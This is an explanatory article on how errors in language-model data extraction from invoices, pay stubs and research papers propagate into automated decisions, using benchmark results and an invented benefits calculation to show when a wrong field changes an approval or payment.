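# How Errors in Extracted Data Fields Affect Automated Decisions

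## From a document to an automatic decision

In data extraction, software reads a document and fills in a structured record with individual values from it. For example, it takes the supplier, invoice date and total from an invoice, or the employer and gross pay from a pay stub. Each named value in the record is a field. Organisations extract fields so that other software can act on them, such as by paying the invoice or by approving or denying an application for benefits. That software normally uses only the record, not the document, so if the gross pay in the record is wrong, the decision will be based on the wrong figure unless a check or a person catches the mistake first.

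Until recently people did most of this copying. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a set of test documents from the software company LlamaIndex, describe office workers who read financial filings, insurance claims and purchase orders and typed the values into a database. Earlier programs took over some of the work, but they needed either a template for each layout or a model trained on labelled examples. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) gives an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year worldwide and reports that template systems were precise on standard forms but failed when the layout varied.

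Language models removed much of that set-up work, which is the main reason the design has spread. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Document Intelligence in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from the business-software company SAP, trace the shift to the cost and slowness of the older methods. A language model can find the total on an invoice from the meaning of the surrounding words, wherever it appears on the page. An organisation can use the same model for a new type of document by describing the fields it wants, and according to *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026), a well-designed prompt can replace training on labelled examples. However, when a template met an unfamiliar layout, it often returned nothing or obvious rubbish, whereas a language model will usually return a plausible value whether or not it is correct. A wrong value that has a valid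 form and raises no warning is a silent error.

### The stages of the chain

The chain starts with a file, which may be a clean PDF, a scan or a phone photograph. In the older design, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the page image into text, and a second model extracts the fields from that text. In the newer design, a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, works directly from the page image. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *OCR or Not?*, using SAP's supply-chain and finance documents. They scored each model with F1, a number out of 100 that combines the share of returned values that were right with the share of wanted values that the model found. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.8 from page images alone and 74.1 from recognised text alone. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on text, with 72.8 against 67.2. Both models are now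 several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current accuracy, but the difference in structure remains. A model that receives only recognised text cannot check it against the page image, so it inherits any digit that OCR misread.

Extraction fills in a schema, which is the list of fields a record must have. Each field has a name, a type such as number or date, and a plain-language description of what belongs there. Zhang and colleagues define the task as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data together with evidence. The evidence is the page and the rectangle on it where the value appears, and this link between a value and its place in the document is called grounding. One schema serves every document of a kind, so a single invoice schema covers all suppliers, however different their invoices look. If the document holds no answer, the correct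 output is null, an explicit marker for an absent value, and an invented answer counts as an error.

Even with a short schema, the correct value can be a matter of convention. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) tested models on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme, a use that counts as high risk under the EU's AI Act. Their schema had four fields per course: academic field, course name, grade and credits. One transcript showed 3.0 theory credits and 1.0 practical credits for the same operating-systems course, and the researchers had a rule that the first number counts. A model without that instruction could reasonably return 1.0, or the sum of 4.0.

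Extracting a single value also takes more than one step. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, distinguishes the characters as printed, the normalised value, and the business meaning. The printed text "1.250,00 EUR" becomes the amount 1250.00 and a currency code, and it takes a further judgment to decide whether that amount is a tax or a total to pay. Software can copy every character correctly and still assign the number to the wrong field.

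Many systems run automatic checks on the record before anything acts on it. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline in commercial use that classifies each document by supplier, splits files that hold several invoices, converts the pages to structured text, extracts the fields and then validates them. The validation step checks, for example, whether the tax number has the proper format, whether subtotal plus tax equals the total, and whether the invoice date falls before the due date.

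The record then goes to the part of the system that makes the decision, which may be a rules engine or an agent. A rules engine is software that applies written if-then rules to a record, and it always returns the same decision for the same record. An agent is a language model that takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. It may interpret the record, look things up and choose its own next step. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, measured how accuracy changes when a conventional solver makes the decision instead of a language model. A model translated a written policy into a logic program once. For each question, a model that saw only the schema then extracted the facts, and the solver worked out the answer. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, three of the four models got between 94% and 100% right this way, but at most 38%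 when they read the whole policy and answered directly.

On 300 income-tax questions, the separated design did less well. All four models scored 31%, although one was far smaller than the rest. Models that differ so much in strength are unlikely to misread the facts equally often, so the fault probably lies in the translated rules, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. A rules engine repeats the error every time it applies a wrong rule. If the rules are correct, the solver adds no errors of its own, and whether the decision is correct depends on the extracted facts.

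When a single agent runs the whole process, the stages are similar but less sharply separated. In *Agent Gym* (2026), an agent with 18 tools processes invoices in nine steps, from classification and extraction through four rounds of validation to a final decision and an audit log. It writes a numbered file at each step. Once it determines that it will reject an invoice, it can skip the remaining validation. This saves work, but if a misread field caused the rejection, the skipped checks cannot catch the error.

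People can step in before the decision, to verify extracted values, or after it, when they audit a sample of cases or hear an appeal. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes the usual arrangement before the decision, in which reviewers verify and correct the data before a business application uses them, and a confidence threshold limits how many documents they see. A confidence score is a system's numerical estimate of how likely a field's value is to be right. Microsoft (2026) recommends using these scores to decide which cases proceed automatically, which go to a person and which need a further check.

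In straight-through processing, no person handles a case between the document's arrival and the decision. Microsoft advertises this as a benefit of its extraction service, Content Understanding. Some published automation rates measure something else. Gosmar and Zenezini report that their pipeline handled 97.0% of 955 documents, but that figure counts the documents that did not fall back on an older OCR system or a manual web portal. Documents that failed a check, or whose confidence fell below a threshold typically set between 80% and 90%, still went to a reviewer, who spent about 45 seconds on each, compared with about 120 seconds for fully manual processing. On a test set of 100 documents, the pipeline got every required field right in 92.5% of cases without human corrections and in 98.5% with them.

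Public agencies have begun to build similar chains. Michigan's health department uses OCR to enter data from pay stubs and other documents into applications for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, and people can verify the data afterwards. The department told reporters that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to the Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A newer AI tool then reviews cases before the state issues the money. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports testimony from the department's chief operating officer that the tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months.

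### An invented benefits case

The following case and its amounts are invented. An applicant seeks a monthly benefit for a household of three and submits a form and a pay stub. The agency's schema has 12 fields: name, date of birth, address, identity number, telephone number, bank account, application date, household size, employer, pay date, pay frequency and gross pay. A language model fills in these fields from the two documents, and a rules engine then decides the application.

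The pay stub shows 1,150 dollars every two weeks. A year has 26 two-week pay periods, so the engine computes monthly income as

1,150 × 26 / 12 = 2,491.67 dollars.

It compares this with the income limit, which is 2,600 dollars a month for a household of three and 2,100 dollars for a household of two. The applicant's income is under the limit for three, so the household qualifies. The benefit is 900 dollars minus 30% of monthly income:

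900 − 0.30 × 2,491.67 = 152.50 dollars.

The correct result is therefore an approval and a payment of $152.50 a month. The formula has the same form as the one in the manual of the Kansas Department for Children and Families (DCF), which sets the food-assistance benefit at the maximum for the household's size minus 30% of its net income. The invented calculation uses only three of the 12 fields: gross pay, pay frequency and household size. The other nine identify the applicant, support the file or specify where to send the money.

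### Field, document and decision accuracy

Suppliers and researchers who report the "accuracy" of such a system may mean any of three measures. Field accuracy is the share of extracted values that are correct. Document accuracy is the share of documents in which every field is correct. Decision accuracy is the share of cases in which the final decision is correct.

Suppose the agency processes 100 applications like the one above. That makes 1,200 values, and if 24 of them are wrong, field accuracy is 98%. Document accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 98%. If the 24 errors fall in 24 different applications, 76 records are fully correct; if they all come from two unreadable scans, 98 are. If errors occurred independently in each field, about 0.98¹², or 78%, of the records would be fully correct. Decision accuracy also depends on which fields are wrong. Twenty-four wrong telephone numbers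 would leave all 100 decisions correct, while 24 wrong household sizes could make as many as 24 decisions wrong. This is why Lonkar objects to certifying a system on an average. He proves that any weighted average of quality scores can rank one system above another that is better on the dimension that matters most.

The gap between the first two measures appears even in short records. *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested document-reading systems with 1,356 questions about mortgage, finance, supply-chain and medical documents, and counted a question as right only if every value in its answer was right. The best system got 96.0% of single values and 90.9% of questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 93.0% and 87.1%. The researchers work for Extend, which sells the top-scoring system, a connection that matters much more for the ranking than for the gap. The questions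 asked for fewer than three values on average, so a 12-field record has considerably more chances to contain an error.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities with 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, measures all three levels. Its lowest level consists of true-or-false judgments about insurance rules, about 23 per claim, and the models receive the claim files as text, so it does not measure extraction itself. However, errors accumulate across extracted fields in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.48% of the individual judgments right, but got every judgment right in only 36.90% of claims. If errors were independent, that accuracy would produce about 35% fully correct claims, so the number of judgments per claim is enough to explain the drop. The model's decision on whether to pay was right in 80.05% of claims.

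Decision accuracy was much higher than 36.90% because in 48.20% of claims the model misjudged at least one rule but still reached the right decision. In another 5.05% of claims, it judged every rule correctly but reached the wrong decision. This was possible because the model made the payment decision in a separate request that did not include its earlier judgments. A rules engine that computes the decision from the judgments could not make this mistake if its rules were correct.

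Some of the hidden errors followed a pattern. On property claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged the rule on whether the contract excludes an expense in 44.00% of cases. It got the same rule wrong in 43.91% of the claims where it made some rule error but still decided correctly. An insurer that scored only the decisions would have counted those claims as successes.

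## How extracted fields go wrong, and how often

An error can enter a record when software converts the file, when the model reads the page, or when the model decides which of several values belongs in a field. The table sorts field errors into seven kinds, with invented examples from the benefits application.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread character | Gross pay of 1,150 dollars becomes 1,750 |
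| Right value in the wrong field | Net pay of 940 dollars goes into the gross pay field |
| Wrong unit or period | A pay frequency of "every two weeks" becomes "twice a month" |
| Outdated version | Household size comes from a form that the applicant has since replaced |
| Invented value | The record holds a telephone number although the applicant left that line blank |
| Omitted value | The pay date is null although the stub shows one |
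| Text lost in conversion | The applicant corrects the address in a footnote, and the converter drops footnotes |

*UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on document images and published typical mistakes. In one, the tax on the document was 2.32 and the model returned 4.32. In another, the model took an address from the wrong nearby line. In a third, the model put the net total in the field for the gross amount, and in a fourth it returned an address that appears nowhere in the image. Reading the characters more accurately would have fixed the tax figure but not the net total, which the model read correctly but put in the wrong field.

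The most likely error depends on the type of document. Zhang and colleagues, whose ExtractBench covers 370 business documents, found that systems looking for a few facts in a long document tend to pick the wrong occurrence of a date or amount. On dense forms, systems typically fill in fields that are blank, and in long lists they leave out rows. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50, and the researchers report that general-purpose models often cut long lists short. Their own company's extraction product scored 94.4% on the long documents, so such a drop is not inevitable.

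Some documents contain several versions of a value and a rule about which one counts. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from the same company, includes a report of an investment manager's shareholdings with three later amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables, and the third amendment has the restatement box ticked on its cover. The correct value of one holding is therefore 164,865, from the last table, but a system that misses the note returns 181,170, from the first.

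### Why most errors are silent

*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), an IBM test on US government forms, found that some very small models returned the schema itself instead of the values. This failure is easy to notice because software that expects a completed record rejects the output immediately. Larger models rarely did this, and instead misread characters, invented values and missed fields. A better model therefore makes fewer errors, but they are harder to notice.

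A schema checks a value's type, but a wrong value usually has the right type. The tax field accepts both 4.32 and 2.32, and you cannot tell from the number 181,170 that an amendment has replaced it.

Checking that an extracted value appears in the document catches some invented values but few other errors. Ji and colleagues measured how often each model's answers appeared in the recognised text of the page. Models with similar rates differed widely in accuracy, because a value can appear on the page but belong to another field.

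Omissions go undetected for a different reason. Null is the correct output for a blank field, so software cannot distinguish a missed value from an absent one unless the field is mandatory. It usually cannot detect missing rows either, because it has no row count to check against.

### What file conversion loses

The model may never receive the text it needs. Many systems convert Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to plain text before a model reads them, and the converters do not reproduce what a person sees on screen. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used converters by placing a unique marker string at each location in a file where text can sit, then checking which strings appeared in the output.

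For 31 kinds of location in a document, at least one converter's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, converters included hidden content, such as hidden spreadsheet rows or a presenter's speaker notes. In the other 12, they left out visible content. The Word converters mostly lost text, and two of the six each dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. If a contract states its fee limit in a footnote, a model that receives text from one of these two converters cannot extract the limit.

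Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell but display it as $1,000 because the cell's format scales it to thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet converters returned 1,000,000. That is often the true amount, and a heading such as "in thousands" explains the display. A model that receives both the full amount and the heading may multiply the amount by a thousand by mistake.

Li also searched 2,229 real files from a public collection of government documents and from national open-data portals. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format materially changed a displayed value. Among the Word files, 56% had text in a footer, 13% had footnotes and 12% had text boxes. These percentages are the share of files where a loss is possible, not the share where a field goes wrong. Many footers hold only a page number or a file name.

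Extraction can also drop colour and highlighting. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, scanned 6,462 Word policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3%, it marked a sentence that states an obligation. They then gave a language model 76 such documents and asked it to list the requirements that the author had singled out. They took the correct answers from the formatting stored in each file, so nobody had to judge which requirements mattered.

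The model had an F1 score of 69.0 out of 100 when the researchers' own converter kept the formatting. It scored 15.0 with Docling, a popular converter that discards colour, and 7.5 with plain text. It scored 58.6 with docx2python, an existing tool that preserves formatting, so the result does not depend on the researchers' software. Highlighting and colour accounted for almost the whole difference. Removing bold, italics or strikethrough changed the score by at most 0.3 points, probably because writers use bold too often for it to distinguish anything.

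Zhao and colleagues designed this task around emphasis, so the drop measures how well a converter preserves emphasis and is weak evidence about ordinary fields. With Docling's output, the model listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements as marked, compared with 1.1% with the researchers' converter, and nothing in the output showed that information was missing. With plain text the rate was only 0.5%, so the model's errors there were mostly omissions. The researchers' own parser had skipped headers, footers, footnotes and tracked changes until they found the problem through an outside benchmark.

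### Accuracy on deliberately hard documents

ExtractBench Pro, published in November 2026, shows where the strongest current systems fail. Its 100 synthetic documents total 2,622 pages and contain 144,141 values to extract. The researchers modelled the layouts on real files and wrote programs that generated each document together with its correct answers. They compared eight commercial extraction services and ten coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to complete a task.

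Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, got 61 documents completely right, the most of any system. GPT-6 Astra got 59 in OpenAI's Codex, and the best extraction service, from the researchers' company LlamaIndex, got 56. The table shows the two leading agents' results by type of challenge. Value F1 is the average score for individual values.

| Challenge | What the system must do | Documents | Opus 5.5: error-free | Opus 5.5: value F1 | Astra: error-free | Astra: value F1 |
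|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation rules | Apply the document's own notes on which values count | 22 | 8 | 97.5 | 6 | 97.2 |
| Custom terminology | Use definitions peculiar to the document | 14 | 10 | 98.5 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Conditional aggregation | Add up only the entries that meet stated conditions | 12 | 4 | 60.9 | 8 | 89.3 |
| Relational diagrams | Follow links in a drawing, such as a pipe network | 20 | 18 | 98.2 | 16 | 98.0 |
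| Charts and maps | Read values from graphics | 25 | 20 | 97.8 | 16 | 94.7 |
| Long single pages | Read pages of extreme proportions | 7 | 1 | 92.1 | 4 | 99.7 |

The two agents got very high value scores on documents with interpretation rules, but few perfect results. These documents hold about 5,500 values each on average, so a system can get 97% of them right and still make more than a hundred errors. Documents with conditional totals hold only about 34 values each, and one misapplied condition can make most of them wrong. The agents also had more trouble with interpretation than with vision. They got most of the diagrams fully right, and a common mistake in their logs was misreading a written rule, such as a condition for including an entry in a total.

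Astra had the higher value F1 overall, 96.3 against 93.1, although Opus 5.5 had two more perfect documents. A difference of two documents out of 100 is too small to rank the systems, especially since the researchers ran each system only once. The three leaders failed on different documents, and 84 of the 100 were error-free for at least one of them. When Opus 5.5 had 30 minutes per document instead of three hours, its number of perfect documents fell to 51.

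These figures come from unusually difficult documents. The researchers aimed for documents that few or none of their trial systems extracted perfectly, included more difficulties than real files usually contain, and then tested some of the same systems on them. An agency that processes one-page pay stubs should expect far more than 61% of its records to be correct, but a firm that extracts totals from amended financial filings has less reason to expect that.

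### Why scores range from 49% to 98%

Published scores differ widely even on easier documents. In the IBM test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of 21,084 fields right and filled in 82.8% of 1,777 forms without an error. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) ran Anthropic's newer claude-sonnet-5 on 800 receipts and scored only 49.0% of 13,859 fields as correct. Since the older model had twice the score, most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

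Error rates vary partly because the documents differ. Barzelay and colleagues filled in government form templates by program, so every value is typed, in English and on a single clean page. Gurram used shop and restaurant receipts from the public CORD collection. The effect of the documents is clearest when one model processes several sets. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as the extractor throughout. It got 60.0% of fields right on a mixture of business documents, 77.2% on notices of large shareholdings and 86.4% on registration forms for foreign agents. Ji and colleagues found similar gaps for GPT-5, which scored 80.6 on English receipts and 17.5 on Chinese contracts.

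Accuracy also depends on the form of the input. In Gurram's main experiments, the model read OCR text, not the image of the receipt. Barzelay and colleagues tested the effect of input format by giving models the same forms in four versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93.3% of fields right from plain text, 96.5% from text with spacing that preserved the columns, 97.3% from the image, and 97.8% from the image and the spaced text together. Plain text was only about four points less accurate than the image on these clean forms, so text input alone is unlikely to explain the 49% figure.

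Poor image quality can cause far more errors. When the IBM team cut the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.8% to 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.7 points. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of the signals it used to predict whether a field was right, the most informative was the OCR software's confidence in its reading of that part of the page.

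Reported error rates also depend on how answers are scored. Ji and colleagues counted any single-character difference as an error, and they gave the models only field names, without descriptions. Harikrishnan and colleagues ignored only capitalization and spaces, so "1,250.00" and "1250.00" would not match. Joshi and colleagues used a matching method that tolerates such differences in format. Gurram scored the same answers by two automatic methods, exact matching and a method that varied by field type. The methods agreed on 92% of receipt fields but only 77% of fields from scanned forms, where many answers are free text.

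Counting different fields can reverse a ranking of models. Gurram's percentages cover only the values a model returned. On that measure, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7% on 400 receipts, ahead of claude-sonnet-5. However, Haiku returned about 13 values per receipt and Sonnet about 17, and leaving doubtful fields empty can raise such a score. ExtractBench gives credit for a correct null, which raises scores on forms with many blank lines.

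Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Gurram reports a comparison with human judgments in which 21% of the receipt values that automatic scoring had marked as errors were correct, and none of the values it had marked as correct were errors. If that share holds for the whole set, about 60% of the fields were right, not 49%. Barzelay and colleagues checked a sample of their best model's errors and traced a quarter to a third of its 2.0% error rate, or 0.5 to 0.7% of all fields, to faulty labels. Ji and colleagues found that some existing datasets listed "correct" values that did not appear in the document at all, and they repaired or removed them.

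Zhang and colleagues built part of the answer key for ExtractBench by running several extraction systems and accepting any value on which they all agreed. This takes much less work than checking every field by hand, and using different families of systems reduces the risk of shared mistakes. But if all the systems make the same mistake, it becomes the official answer, and a system that extracts the correct value is marked wrong.

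None of these scores predicts how well a model will do on a particular agency's pay stubs. To find out, the agency needs to test the model on a sample of its own documents, using its own schema, and have people check the answers by hand.

### Extraction from research papers

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather the published evidence on a question by a fixed method, face the same problem with more difficult documents. They copy patient numbers, outcomes and costs from dozens of articles into a table, and health agencies may base funding decisions on the result. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used an AI review platform to repeat a conventional review of the economic burden of advanced pancreatic cancer. One person compared each extracted item with the conventional review's table, and a senior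 reviewer settled disagreements.

On average, 72.93% of the items were correct, 13.35% were incorrect, 7.92% were missing and 5.28% were incomplete. No article had every item correct, and the best reached 88.46%. The platform invented no data, which the researchers attribute to its restriction to the supplied PDFs. Incorrect items still outnumbered missing ones, and they are harder to notice in a table of results because they look like any other entry.

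Cost figures were wrong most often, at 25.37%, compared with 8.93% for patient characteristics. Articles report costs inconsistently, so a person or model has to interpret them before copying them. Patient characteristics had the most missing items, at 17.86%. The platform did best on health service use, such as hospital stays, getting 84.18% correct. The study covered one platform and one topic, and the drug company Astellas funded it, so the averages may not apply to other reviews. The differences between types of data are likely to apply more widely, because they come from how articles report each type.

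An effect size in a research paper is also meaningful only in combination with the two variables it relates, their roles, and the statistical method behind it. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested two language models on articles from five scientific fields. Performance was moderate when a question concerned a single property and close to zero when the models had to return complete results. Typical failures included swapping the roles of two variables and attaching a number to the wrong analysis. Such errors put a correct value in the wrong field, so a reviewer who checks only whether each number appears in the article would miss them.

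### Errors cluster within documents

Field errors cluster, because a blurred scan makes every field on it harder to read and one misunderstood rule can affect a whole table. ExtractBench Pro gives exact counts for three of its documents. Missing the restatement in a shareholding report makes 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. In a hotel statement, overlooking the special definition of a "hosted" booking can make 27 of 168 fields wrong. In a broadcasting report, failing to apply the limit on one programme's points makes 21 of 35 fields wrong.

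The IBM results show the same tendency on ordinary forms. GPT-4o extracted 94.8% of fields correctly from forms averaging about 12 fields. If errors were independent, about 53% of forms would be fully correct, but 64.3% were. Part of the difference arises because forms vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be error-free. The rest suggests that errors were concentrated in fewer forms than would be expected by chance.

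Gurram measured clustering with the design effect, the factor by which grouping reduces the information in a sample. It was 2.15 for the receipts, 1.84 for scanned English forms and 2.04 for German ones. A check of 1,000 receipt fields therefore gives about as much information as a check of 465 unrelated fields. An organisation that tests 1,000 fields from a few dozen documents will be overconfident in its error rate, and a guarantee about the accuracy of unreviewed fields can fail if it relies on fields being independent. Clustering can also help a reviewer, because an error in one field is a reason to check the rest of that document.

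## How a wrong field changes the result of fixed rules

In the invented benefits case, the correct record leads to an approval and a payment of $152.50 a month. If the model gets one of the 12 fields wrong, the rules engine still applies its rules correctly, so any change in the result comes from the wrong field.

If the model misspells the employer's name, the result stays the same because the formula does not use the name. If the model reads the gross pay as 1,105 dollars instead of 1,150, monthly income falls to 2,394.17 dollars. The household still qualifies, but the engine pays 181.75 dollars a month, which is 29.25 dollars too much. If the model reads the pay frequency as weekly, the engine multiplies the pay by 52 instead of 26, calculates a monthly income of 4,983.33 dollars, and flips the decision from approval to denial.

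The table puts these errors beside three more, each of them the only mistake in its record.

| Error in the record | Monthly income, dollars | Decision | Monthly payment, dollars | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,491.67 | Approve | 152.50 | |
| Employer's name misspelt | 2,491.67 | Approve | 152.50 | Absorbed |
| Gross pay read as 1,105 | 2,394.17 | Approve | 181.75 | Shifted |
| Pay frequency read as twice a month | 2,300.00 | Approve | 210.00 | Shifted |
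| Net pay of 940 in the gross pay field | 2,036.67 | Approve | 289.00 | Shifted |
| Pay frequency read as weekly | 4,983.33 | Deny | 0 | Flipped |
| Household size read as 2 | 2,491.67 | Deny | 0 | Flipped |

All six are silent errors. An applicant may notice a denial and appeal, but a household that receives $136.50 too much has less reason to question the amount, so an overpayment can easily last longer than a wrong denial.

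### Why the same mistake can matter or not

When a rule compares a number with a limit, whether an error changes the decision depends on how far the correct number is from the limit. The limit of 2,600 dollars a month corresponds to a two-weekly pay of 1,200 dollars, and this applicant's pay is 50 dollars below that. A misreading that raises the pay by more than 50 dollars reverses the decision. Any other misreading of the pay changes the payment by 65 cents for each dollar of error.

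Suppose the model misreads exactly one digit of 1,150. There are 36 ways to do this, since each of the four digits can turn into nine others. Sixteen of them put the pay above 1,200 dollars and cause a denial, and all 16 change one of the first two digits. If an applicant earns 700 dollars every two weeks, no single-digit misreading can reach 1,200, so the same rate of single-digit errors cannot cause a denial.

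The effect of an error also depends on whether it moves the value toward the limit or away from it. An applicant who earns 1,250 dollars is over the limit and should receive nothing. If the model reads that pay as 7,250 dollars, the 6,000-dollar error does not change the decision, because the applicant is denied either way. If it reads 1,150 dollars, an error of only 100 dollars causes the agency to start paying a household that does not qualify.

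Some fields select a branch of the rules, so even a small error in them can change the result substantially. Pay frequency determines whether the engine multiplies pay by 52, 26, 24 or 12, so recording "weekly" instead of "biweekly" doubles the applicant's calculated income. Household size determines the income limit and the maximum benefit, so an error of one person can make the applicant ineligible.

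Other fields are used to find records elsewhere. The benefit formula ignores the identity number, but many agencies would use it to search a wage register for other jobs. If one digit is wrong, the search may return another person's wages, or it may return nothing, and the engine may then treat the applicant as having no other income. An error in the employer's name is harmless in the invented case only because no search uses the name. An agency can therefore decide that errors in a field are harmless only after considering every use of it, including searches that run before the rules.

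Missing values can cause errors when the software replaces them with a default. If the pay frequency is null and the engine treats it as monthly, it calculates an income of 1,150 dollars and a payment of 555 dollars, which is 402.50 dollars too much. If the gross pay is null and the engine counts it as zero, the household receives the full 900 dollars. An engine that stops and requests the missing value avoids both errors but delays the decision.

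Defaults are often a legitimate part of a policy. An airline charges no overweight fee unless a bag is overweight, so a program that encodes its policy needs a rule for when nobody has mentioned excess weight. Nair and colleagues, whose logic programs are described in the first section, chose a form of logic that supports such defaults, so the solver can still reach an answer when facts are missing. But the solver then treats a bag whose weight the model failed to extract the same as a bag of normal weight. The researchers suggest asking a person when a key fact is absent.

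### From field errors to decision errors

A simple formula connects field errors to decision errors. Let p be the error rate of a field, and let s be the chance that an error in that field changes the decision. For the 12 fields of the benefits schema, the rate of decisions that extraction makes wrong is roughly

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₁₂s₁₂.

Extraction can make a decision wrong only if at least one field is wrong. For each field, p × s is the chance that both the field and the decision are wrong. The sum of these products over all fields covers every case, but it counts a wrong decision twice when the record has two wrong fields. The sum is therefore too high, though only slightly when errors are rare and scattered across records.

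In practice, an agency would estimate s by changing one field at a time and leaving the rest correct. This takes less work but can miss the effect of combined errors. If the applicant had two jobs and the model read the pay from each job 30 dollars too high, the two errors together would push the household over the limit, although neither would alone.

Suppose that every field has an error rate of 2%. For the applicant on 1,150 dollars, nine of the fields have an s of zero. For gross pay, s is 16/36 if every error is a random misreading of one digit. For pay frequency, it is 1/3 if the three wrong values are equally likely, since only "weekly" causes a denial. For household size, it is 1/2 if the model is as likely to read the number too low as too high. The decision error rate is then

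0.02 × (16/36 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 0.026, or 2.6%.

An error in any of these three fields also changes the payment, so about 6% of such cases would end in a wrong amount or a wrong denial.

A common shortcut that leaves out s gives an estimate of wrong decisions about eight times too high here. It counts every record with at least one wrong field as a wrong decision, which is 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% of records. The estimate is too high mostly because nine of the 12 fields have no influence on the decision. The three that do are all correct in 0.98³ = 94.1% of records.

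Errors that cluster in a few bad documents also distort the figure. In the extreme case, where every error falls in the same 2% of records, at most 2% of decisions can be wrong.

Errors can also offset each other. If the model reads the pay as 1,250 dollars, that mistake alone leads to a denial. If it also reads the frequency as twice a month, income comes out at 2,500 dollars, the household qualifies, and the payment is 150 dollars, only 2.50 dollars less than the correct amount. Correcting only one of the two fields can then make the result worse, since fixing the frequency but not the pay would lead to a denial.

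The shortcut can understate risk as well as overstate it. If average field accuracy stays at 98% but the model misreads gross pay in 10% of records and every other field in about 1.3%, the share of fully correct records barely changes, from 78.5% to 78.2%. The decision error rate for this applicant, however, more than doubles, from 2.6% to 5.5%. An organisation that tracks only the share of fully correct records would miss this increase.

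An agency needs the average s across its whole caseload, including applicants near the limit and far from it. A rules engine makes this easy to compute, because the agency can change a value, rerun the rules and see whether the decision changes. When a language model applies a policy written in prose, it is much harder to tell whether a change in the evidence would change the decision. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a verifier trained to judge this, using cases in which changes to the evidence did or did not change a condition and the final decision. The verifier did better than six alternative methods, but correctly judged whether a piece of evidence was critical in only 68.28% of cases.

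The formula leaves out wrong decisions that do not come from extraction errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a system that reviews food-assistance cases, assumes that a language model can detect data-entry errors by comparing the record with the case file. The model cannot detect income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, because the file does not mention it. Even perfect extraction would not correct those errors. The formula also gives wrong denials and wrong approvals the same weight, although their consequences differ.

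### An experiment with four sets of rules

The policy-as-logic experiment that Nair and colleagues at IBM published in August 2026 makes it possible to separate extraction errors from rule errors. In the separated design, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the logic programs and four open-weight models extracted the facts: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and IBM's own Granite 4.1 8B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, so Granite is by far the smallest. Because all four models supplied facts to the same programs, any difference between their scores must come from the facts they extracted.

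The questions covered airline fees, income tax, player transactions in the NBA (the US basketball league) and workplace conduct. The conduct questions asked whether a message was safe or unsafe under a human-resources policy. The other three sets come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a test built on American Airlines' baggage policy, the tax rules of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the NBA's 2023 labour agreement. Its airline and tax questions use randomly generated passengers and taxpayers, and scripts computed the correct answers. People who knew the NBA's rules wrote the transaction questions by hand.

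The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right in the separated design. The figure in brackets is the same model's score when it read the whole policy and answered directly, without a worked example.

| Rules | Questions | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 300 | 100 (38) | 94 (1) | 97 (1) | 61 (1) |
| Income tax | 300 | 31 (7) | 31 (2) | 31 (0) | 31 (0) |
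| NBA transactions | 216 | 48 (25) | 50 (39) | 49 (27) | 36 (32) |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 96 (95) | 94 (96) | 97 (96) | 93 (96) |

The airline results separate extraction errors from rule errors most clearly. GPT-OSS got all 300 fees right, so the translated rules must be correct for all 300 questions. Granite used the same rules but got 39% of the fees wrong, so those errors must all come from the facts it extracted.

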